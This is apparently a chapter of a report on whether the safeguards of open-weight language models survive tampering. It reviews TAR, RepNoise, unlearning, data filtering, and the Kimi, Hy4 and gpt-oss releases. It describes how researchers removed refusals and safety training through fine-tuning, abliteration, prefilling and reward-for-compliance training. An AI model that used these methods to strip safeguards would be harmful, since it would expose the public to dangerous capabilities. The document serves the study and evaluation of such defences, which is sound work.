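The safeguard Meta does mention is additional safety training, which it says Muse Spark Open received because open weights raise considerations of their own. Meta writes that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) explains that these considerations arise because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own. Unless Meta used a method that resists further training, the additional safety training does little against anyone who retrains the model. Meta's release came with support for retraining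 through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

Since Llama 2, Meta had strengthened its case for release considerably by adding thresholds for dangerous ability, comparisons with named models and a written commitment to fine-tune a frontier model before publishing its weights. If Meta honoured that commitment for Muse Spark Open, the fine-tuned model's scores would be better evidence for the release than any refusal rate. In the announcement, however, Meta still addressed the problem of modification as it had in 2023, by training the model to refuse more reliably.

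## Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

Meta's additional safety training for Muse Spark Open would be a stronger reason to publish the weights if nobody could remove its effects by fine-tuning. Researchers have been working on such tamper-resistant safeguards since at least 2023. If they succeeded, the early argument for release would mostly hold again.

Developers also have a legal motive to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that tort law expects developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer may fall short of that standard if criminals can easily customise its model.

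### What the safeguard has to survive

Tamirisa and colleagues describe a developer who publishes a protected model and an attacker who then changes its weights. The developer succeeds if the model was good at ordinary tasks before the attack and is still bad at harmful ones after it. Without the first condition, the developer could succeed trivially by replacing the weights with random numbers.

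Safeguards also need to be designed against an attacker with a limited budget. Someone who can afford to pretrain a comparable model does not need to remove this one's safeguards, so they only have to withstand attacks that cost less than pretraining. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) therefore define a successful defence in terms of the attacker's training budget. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) as an example of a reasonable limit.

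### The objective

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, a program repeatedly attacks the model, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that later attacks recover less. As an optimisation problem, this has two levels. On the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from the developer's weights θ and fine-tunes them into new weights θ′:

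θ′ = attack(θ)

On the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR × (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(θ′)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- **attack** is a short fine-tuning run that the program picks at random from a set of simulated attacks. In the main experiments each run had 64 steps, and the developer's side made 750 updates.
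- **L_TR**, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the model is still bad at the hazardous subject after the attack.
- **L_retain** is low if the model still predicts harmless text well. It also includes a penalty for activations that drift away from those the model had before this stage of training.
- **λ_TR** and **λ_retain** set the balance between the two goals. Tamirisa and colleagues gave tamper resistance three or four times the weight of retained ability.

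Improving θ requires estimating how a small change in θ would alter θ′, which is impractical to calculate exactly through dozens of updates. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as if it added a fixed change to the weights, so that any adjustment that would improve θ′ can be applied directly to θ.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious option is to maximise the attacker's own loss, but the model then learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead minimised the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

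L_TR = sum over possible next tokens of p log p

where p is the probability the model gives each token. This quantity is lowest when the model considers every token equally likely, which means it has no idea how the hazardous text continues. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its run.

### Two defences and their designers' results

Rosati and several of the same co-authors had published a simpler defence a few months earlier, in *Representation Noising* (2024). Their method, RepNoise, simulates no attacks. It changes the activations that harmful text produces inside the model, by minimising

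L(harmless text) − α L(harmful answers) + β KL(activations on harmful text ‖ random noise)

where L is the usual prediction loss and α and β set the balance. The first term preserves ordinary ability and the second makes harmful answers less probable. In the third, KL is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so reducing it makes the activations at each layer look like noise. The reasoning was that harmful fine-tuning mostly uses information the model already has, as the researchers found by training a simple classifier on the activations. If the information were gone, an attacker would have little to recover.

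The defence has to change the model's lower layers. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all of the protection disappeared when researchers held those layers fixed during defensive training, while holding the upper layers fixed made almost no difference.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, the protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of the test questions. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence, and did not consider other ways of changing the weights.

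Tamirisa and colleagues got much worse results for RepNoise when they compared it with TAR. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded an average of 74.5 per cent of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5 per cent against an ordinary Llama 3. The comparison is rough because the two models had different starting points, but it gives no sign of a lasting benefit.

TAR's best results were on hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The table compares TAR with RMU, a method that tries to make a model forget hazardous material but does not train it against attacks.

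| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | Other academic knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU looked about as good as TAR before attacks, but worse after them. TAR still kept the average score near chance after attacks, though it lowered scores on other knowledge by 10.6 percentage points. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 simulated adversaries.

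TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals, which is what the early release assessments needed. In its designers' own tests, jailbreak prompts still succeeded against the TAR version 63.9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR showed more promise for keeping a model ignorant of particular subjects.

### The re-test

In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024), by a group from Princeton and Google, tested both defences again. Xiangyu Qi, one of its two lead authors, had led the 2023 experiments that removed Llama 2's refusals with ten examples. The group tested the protected models that the original teams had published, and used only the kinds of attack those teams had said the models could resist.

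Qi and colleagues' smallest change was to repeat each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The RepNoise team's code had always used the same order, and with that order Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results. When they shuffled the examples, the worst of the five runs at two of the three training intensities left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2-Chat after the same attack.

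They found the same problem in TAR. The protected model scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions before any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three particular attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45 per cent. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 per cent, close to the score of the original Llama 3. The published figures were within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported real runs. But an attacker can keep trying, and an attack that works in one run out of five has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten.

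Qi and colleagues then replaced the original teams' training code with a widely used public library, which made the attacks more reliable. With this code, the RepNoise model was no better protected than ordinary Llama 2-Chat. A modest change to the training schedule largely restored the TAR model's biology score every time, without noticeably more computation. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had worked by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that the attacker's updates damaged the model. That is close to the weakness Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid when they chose their loss function.

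The original TAR results showed part of the problem. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a common form of fine-tuning, which needs little compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, largely defeated the safeguard. But only two of their 28 attacks used this method, and their main table gave the average across all 28. If 26 attacks left a model at 27 per cent, for example, and two restored it to 65, the average would be just under 30. Qi and colleagues argue that the two failures should have had more emphasis, since an attacker would choose the method that works.

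The wording of the questions also affected the scores. Qi and colleagues found that the first published TAR model scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning when they put the biology questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers from the model's full output. For RepNoise, they found that 75.3 per cent of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the test gave little evidence of how the defence would perform on new questions.

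Finally, they measured what TAR had done to the rest of the model. The figures below are for its second published version.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

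The fall on MMLU matches what Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but a multiple-choice test of knowledge does not reveal the collapse in mathematics. Qi and colleagues attribute that collapse to the model producing nonsensical text, which it also often did in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Few developers would publish such a model. The protected model also answered more harmful requests than the original, so the defence against one danger had weakened the ordinary safety tuning against others.

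This re-test covered two methods on two fairly small models, and it does not prove that tamper resistance is impossible. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made some attacks less reliable, and they credit both teams with defining their attackers clearly enough for others to check the claims.

### How the designers responded

Qi and colleagues corresponded with both teams and thank members of each for comments on the manuscript. After the re-test of the first TAR model was complete, the TAR team independently released a second. The team explained that biology texts had been accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability, which had kept the first model from forgetting properly. The second model no longer gave better answers in the chat format, but it still failed under repeated fine-tuning and was far more likely to answer harmless biology questions with gibberish.

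In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning instead of thousands. They acknowledge that protection varies with the type and intensity of fine-tuning, but maintain that TAR is much stronger than earlier methods and that its designers can patch specific weaknesses once they find them. They also thank five of the researchers who re-tested TAR for useful discussions.

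Patching is a reasonable way to make progress in research. It helps less with a released model, because the attacker already has a copy and can choose an attack after the developer has settled on a defense.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. TAR's first stage and RMU are both forms of it. If unlearning worked, it would support a release better than refusals could, because an attacker who removed the refusals would still have a model that lacked the knowledge. The developer could then argue that even the modified model was harmless.

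However, a model may score low on hazardous questions either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has the knowledge but cannot produce it when asked in a certain way. Qi and colleagues propose a test to tell these apart. If a model has really forgotten a subject, training it on something else should not restore its knowledge of that subject.

Both defences failed this test. RepNoise models largely recovered their ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. TAR's biology score largely recovered after training on harmless texts from a biology dataset, which the safeguard was supposed to leave alone. The RepNoise result is clearer because its 100 examples were unrelated to the harmful questions and so couldn't have taught the model the answers. The TAR model may have learned some answers afresh from the biology texts, since WMDP asks about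 expert knowledge that borders on weapons work.

Qi and colleagues note that a group led by Jakub Łucki found much the same in other unlearning methods at around the same time. The results fit earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning usually hid a capability without removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude more generally that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

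This makes the usual evidence for unlearning hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues observed that WMDP scores can be unrelated to whether a model has lost certain kinds of weapons knowledge. A model might fail to pick the right letter in a multiple-choice question but still be able to explain the answer in a paragraph. Before reporting that a model has unlearned something, a developer would at least have to test it with questions in different formats and test it again after training it on unrelated data.

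A related technique suppresses a concept such as violence in the model's internal representations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *Second Key Update*, that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse this too. They call the technical protections for open-weight models immature overall, but regard leaving harmful topics out of the pretraining data as more robust.

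### Comparisons from 2026

In 2024, each team chose its own attacks and measure of success, so their defences were difficult to compare. *TamperTest*, a 2026 benchmark, applies a common procedure to several open-weight models. Earlier tests usually measured safety and ability once before an attack and once after. TamperTest measures both throughout the fine-tuning run and condenses the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral. The extra measurements can distinguish a safeguard that fails gradually from one that collapses early, even if both give the same results at the end of the run. They also revealed failures in existing defences.

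A single number summarizing a whole run is useful for ranking methods, but the worst point in the run is more informative for a release decision, because an attacker can save a copy of the model at any step and stop when it is most harmful.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) questions the focus on fine-tuning. The defences it tests were designed for an attacker who has to teach the model something harmful, but an attacker may only need to bring out what the model learned in pretraining. The paper reports that two methods that involve no training, abliteration and prefilling (supplying the opening words of the answer), each significantly raised the success rate of attacks on protected models.

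*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, makes a similar argument. People who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, so resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. The study examines three models, one of which received safety training from pretraining onwards.

Research on defences against abliteration mostly left out fine-tuning, so the published evidence for each defence generally covers only one of the two kinds of attack.

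Even a defence that performed as claimed might cost little to break. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, probably cost about $200. At that rate, the 500 steps in most of the TAR attacks would cost about $10, and 5,000 steps about $100. Those prices are for small models. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to break a safeguard changes with model size, and considers this a crucial question for safeguards in general. If larger models need many more steps, and each step also costs more, a tamper-resistant safeguard could become a real obstacle. If the number stays about the same, the only obstacle would be the cost of running a large model.

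### Durability claims in release documents

Qi and colleagues advise developers to say exactly which modifications a safeguard resists, and compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Similarly, a developer might state in a release document that no run in a specified set of fine-tuning attacks, up to a specified number of steps, raised the model's biology score above a certain level, and that it did not test abliteration. The experiments so far don't come close to supporting an unqualified claim that a model's safeguards are tamper-resistant.

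Based on the failures they found, they also recommend that developers repeat each attack and report the worst outcome, use well-tested attack software, design some attacks specifically to defeat the safeguard, and test a wide range of the model's ordinary abilities for damage. A more modest claim, such as that a safeguard survives harmless fine-tuning, can still be useful. Such a safeguard would protect companies that adapt a model for their own products, even if a determined attacker could remove it.

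Tests by a safeguard's own designers are weak evidence of its robustness, even when the designers are careful and honest. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their attacks early in the project and added others when an attack broke an intermediate version of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means they had adjusted the method until it passed most of the tests they later reported. Passing those tests is therefore little evidence that TAR would withstand an attack they had not tried. Outsiders found such attacks within about four months, which was possible because both original teams had published their protected models and code.

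Before publishing a model, a developer needs to give independent testers the protected weights and enough time to attack them. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions no such testing, so it gives no grounds for treating the model's safeguards as durable. Without such tests, a risk assessment should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and it should measure what the model can do without them. Casper and colleagues also recommend tampering with models for this purpose.

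## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning fails under fine-tuning largely because the knowledge is still in the model. Data filtering aims to keep it out by removing hazardous documents before pretraining.

Knowledge left out of the training data should be harder to restore than refusals are to remove. Training Llama 2 on a few harmful subjects also removed its refusals on others, but such training does not teach a model facts about those other subjects. If the original data contained nothing about how a laboratory altered a particular virus, training on a hundred compliant answers about fraud will not supply that information. The attacker needs accurate text on the subject itself, and a novice may be unable to find it or tell whether it is right. However, a capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science it did learn.

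### Filtering out biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to filter out expert-level biology that borders on weapons work, such as how to modify viruses, and compared the resulting models with one trained on unfiltered data.

Their full filter had two stages:

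1. **Keyword list.** A Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subjects. A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, as about 92 per cent did.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest and rejected those it rated as too close to the target.

The classifier matters because a word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless texts. It added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier only in the last phase of pretraining, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5 per cent.

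O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the WMDP biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them twice through the same 24,453 documents. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any comparable study they found, and took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted throughout. The researchers report that filtering improved on safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. Their main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on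 harmful text.

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no attack | Scores below the ordinary model | Scores slightly lower still |
| Answers rated separately, no attack | About chance | Slightly above the filtered model |
| Fine-tuning on the hazardous subject | Resists for about 10,000 steps | Gives way far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Quickly stops working |
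| Answer supplied in the prompt | Does well | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

The Wikipedia result is the clearest sign that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because they passed the kind of test Qi and colleagues had proposed for unlearning. Only an attack that interfered with the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well. It raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores in the other format, so it may have improved their guessing rather than their knowledge.

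O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no net loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic knowledge outside biology. They still warn that removing this much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The researchers also added false biology to the training data by having another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors. They thought a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the biology questions.

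These were weak models by the standards of 2025. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50 per cent on the standard biology test, and none had received instruction tuning. The same filtering may not work as well on a much larger model, which might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The keyword list also came from the test's accompanying documents, so the filter was probably better at removing knowledge covered by the test than knowledge that would matter in a real threat.

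O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training text to be an attacker's bottleneck, rather than the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. An attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble the real equivalent. This estimate is plausible, but nobody in the study tried to assemble such a collection, and the simulated attacker got its text for free.

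### Information supplied from outside

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, even though they had never learned the subject.

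Many people now run models with a search tool, which can automatically find text containing the knowledge left out of training. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across most attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model which depends on a search tool probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the search tool directly. This is right for facts that a person can look up and use as they are. It is less convincing when the hard part is understanding a paper or combining several, since a model may do that much better than a novice. Filtering therefore protects best against requests for hard-to-find information, and less against someone who has already collected the right papers and wants help with them.

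### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI used data filtering to limit the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights, which the company planned to publish by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found that cyber material and vulnerability research had got into two later parts of the training. One was mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that concentrates on selected subjects. The other was the reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding data.

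The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. A similar version without the measures scored 90.5 per cent. No outside group had verified the results. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

If the two versions differed only in the cyber material, the gap of 9.5 points measures the effect of removing it, which a single score could not do. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The benchmark may understate the effect, because the better version already solves nine tasks in ten and the gap could be wider on harder ones.

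How firmly the gap supports even this depends on the number of tasks, which The Indian Express does not give. If the benchmark had n tasks and each version tried each task once, the standard error of the difference would be roughly

√(0.905 × 0.095 / n + 0.81 × 0.19 / n)

With 100 tasks this is 4.9 points, so a gap of 9.5 could be partly luck. With 1,000 tasks it is 1.5 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

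The gap says much less about what an attacker could do. An attacker can usually try again. If K3.1 Pro had an independent 81 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt, two attempts would succeed

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96 per cent

of the time, which is more than the unfiltered version managed in one. The calculation would be wrong if the failures were concentrated in tasks that K3.1 Pro can never solve, and in that case filtering would have removed something useful to an attacker. A list of the tasks that only the unfiltered version solved would help to settle this. Nor does a lower score show that the model is below a dangerous level, since 81 per cent on this benchmark might already be enough to cause serious harm.

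Moonshot did not claim otherwise. Its stated aim was not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This marginal-risk argument sets a high bar for objectors, because the absolute frontier presumably includes closed models. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests of the earlier Kimi K3 by American and British government evaluators. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Moonshot could improve on K3 considerably without passing those models.

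But attackers can download K3, unlike the leading closed models, and by Moonshot's own account the new model is better at hacking than K3. As long as some closed model stayed ahead, Moonshot could meet its aim with every release and still increase the hacking ability available to everyone.

The most important question for an open release is whether fine-tuning can close the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions. The Indian Express does not describe a test of this among Moonshot's results. A direct test would fine-tune both versions on the same hacking data and record their scores as training proceeds. The amount of training needed to bring the filtered version up to 90.5 per cent would be a fair measure of the protection. The unfiltered version needs the same training because it might improve too, in which case the filtered version could pass 90.5 per cent and still be behind.

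Evidence from other models suggests that later training can add a good deal of capability. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how reinforcement learning on cyber tasks raised the score of a model with 9 billion weights from 31.3 to 47.0 per cent on Xiaomi's own cyber benchmark. Xiaomi released the training tasks publicly. The benchmark resembled those tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of hacking, and a small model with a low score has more room to improve than K3.1 Pro. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cyber work, found only a modest gain from further training on the harder task of turning a flaw into a working exploit.

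Neither experiment shows what would happen to K3.1 Pro, but they weaken one argument for filtering out hacking knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expected the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training data, but some of that data is already public for hacking. Computing power is a larger obstacle with K3.1 Pro than with their small models, because few people can afford to fine-tune a model with 3 trillion weights.

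### Hy4

The following month, on 4 November, Tencent announced its Hy4 model as a hosted model and promised the weights and system cards, which document a model's safety tests, within days (Tencent, 2026). The weights followed on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The model has 770 billion weights and uses 49 billion at a time.

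Tencent limited the cybersecurity training data to what it calls defensive content. It excluded exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It kept material on repairing vulnerabilities and writing proofs of concept, according to *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

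A proof of concept is a program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Defenders need one to confirm what they have to fix, but an attacker can use it as the starting point for an exploit. Any line between permitted and forbidden knowledge leaves grey areas like this one, and O'Brien and colleagues avoided drawing a line by using an existing benchmark as their target.

IT之家 reports that two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited Hy4 and found no obvious risk from offensive capabilities. This supports filtering less strongly than Moonshot's comparison does, because the low risk could be due to the model's general limits rather than the missing data. The audit was also internal. A worst-case estimate would require auditing a version retrained on the excluded subjects, and neither IT之家 nor Reuters describes one.

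An earlier version of Hy4 may also reduce the benefit of filtering. Tencent published the weights of a preview in August, and the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, says that the company built training data with its own specialists, including security experts. If the preview's data included the offensive material, an attacker could start from the preview instead. Filtering would then protect only to the extent that the finished model is better than the preview in other ways.

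For biology, Tencent relied on its test results. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports the company's conclusion that Hy4 could not meaningfully make harmful experiments easier. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* adds that the model has substantial knowledge of biology but is worse than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments. The published descriptions of Hy4's filtering concern cyber data. So both Chinese companies used the method in cybersecurity, where it had less experimental support than in biology.

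Politics helps explain that choice. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson link the new Chinese models' reduced cyber abilities to this proposal.

### Whether hacking can be separated from coding

One objection to both releases is that hacking is mostly programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it doesn't do what its writer intended, write a program that takes advantage of this, and fix that program when it fails. A model learns these skills from ordinary software work, which developers will not remove from the training data because coding is one of the main things customers want. Dangerous biology seems easier to isolate, since a developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses without harming a model's ability to write software or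 draft a contract.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Being rude or attempting a harmful request, for example, doesn't require rare facts. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of their training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning either.

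Hacking depends partly on specialised knowledge, such as the details of a known flaw or the tricks for getting around a particular memory protection, and partly on a general skill at reasoning about code. On this view, filtering should remove some of a model's hacking ability and leave the rest, which is consistent with Moonshot's scores of 90.5 and 81.0 per cent. The scores are evidence against the claim that filtering does nothing to reduce cyber ability, but they also show how much of that ability can survive when a developer removes the cyber material and keeps the code.

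Defenders of cyber filtering can reply that the most damaging attacks need more than good coding. *Feyospace-v1* reports that Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities but fell well short of them in the simulated network attack. If long attacks and difficult exploits depend on specialised practice, removing that practice could have the most effect on the attacks with the greatest potential harm. This is the best argument for what Moonshot did. If this argument is right, the filtered version should fall further behind the unfiltered one on the network attack than it did on the internal benchmark. If the two gaps were about equal, general coding and planning ability would be the likelier explanation for success in long attacks.

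The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in biology is probably worse in cybersecurity. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of flaws and how to exploit them. A coding model with a search tool can read one, write the exploit and test it. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, and a mistake may take weeks to discover.

Filtering also makes models less useful to defenders, who often need to attack their own systems to find the weak points. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that receives little attention. A model trained without material on penetration testing will be worse at this. A well-funded attacker can restore some of the missing skill by further training, but a hospital's IT department probably can't.

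Filtering still has some value for cyber, since it makes misuse harder and removes some ability that a refusal would only hide. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk. A developer that considers the remaining risk too high can keep the weights private, as Alibaba did with the latest version of its flagship Qwen model.

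## gpt-oss: OpenAI fine-tunes its own model for the worst case

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure directly how dangerous an attacker could make it. Knowing what a developer left out of the training data is not enough to determine this. OpenAI trained the model to comply with harmful requests, trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the results with models already available.

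The release consisted of two text-only models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger model for its tests because it is more capable. It described the tests in the paper by Wallace and colleagues and, on the same day, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Some figures differ because the paper covers a near-final version of the model and the card covers the released one.

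### Could an attacker bring the model to "High"?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for tracking AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by helping novices create known biological threats.

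OpenAI first confirmed that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three areas. It then asked two further questions:

1. Could attackers fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models?

The first question requires a worst-case estimate and the second an estimate of marginal risk. OpenAI had already told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that a rigorous assessment should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

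OpenAI still ran refusal tests. gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 97.9 per cent of the time in each of four categories of jailbreak prompts. But OpenAI reported these results as the model's default behaviour and did not use them to answer either question.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Lack of money alone would not explain the second assumption. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is

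2.1 million × $2 = $4.2 million

which the same attacker might be able to afford. This leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so the attacker would mainly be short of the knowledge needed to make such a run succeed.

Wallace and colleagues did not try to raise the model's ability in AI self-improvement. They judged gpt-oss to be far from the High threshold, which requires a model to be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. They also expected little gain from further training on software and research tasks, because the model's ordinary training had already included many of them.

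### Training away refusals, then training for ability

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning had two parts. The first removed refusals through reinforcement learning. In general terms, this looks for weights θ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of reward(request, answer), with answers written by the model with weights θ

Safety tuning rewards the model for refusing harmful requests. OpenAI instead rewarded it for complying, and the refusal rate fell to nearly zero. With minor adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

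Most of the early experiments on Llama 2 trained the model to imitate example answers. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on answers it writes itself. They found that this largely preserved the model's ability to reason through a problem in writing before answering.

The second part tried to make the model better at dangerous tasks. For biology, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser while reasoning, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores in this area. The training data combined public and internal biology questions, some written with experts. OpenAI also trained the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data probably required more expertise than a novice has. This makes the test a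 better upper estimate of what a novice could achieve.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. OpenAI reserved professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training.

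A model with a browser can cheat by looking up published solutions, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained them and any page that showed the hidden text of a challenge. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating with the browser in the cyber tests.

OpenAI published only a general description of the method and did not release the modified weights. This gives attackers less to work with, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment exactly.

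### The results in biology

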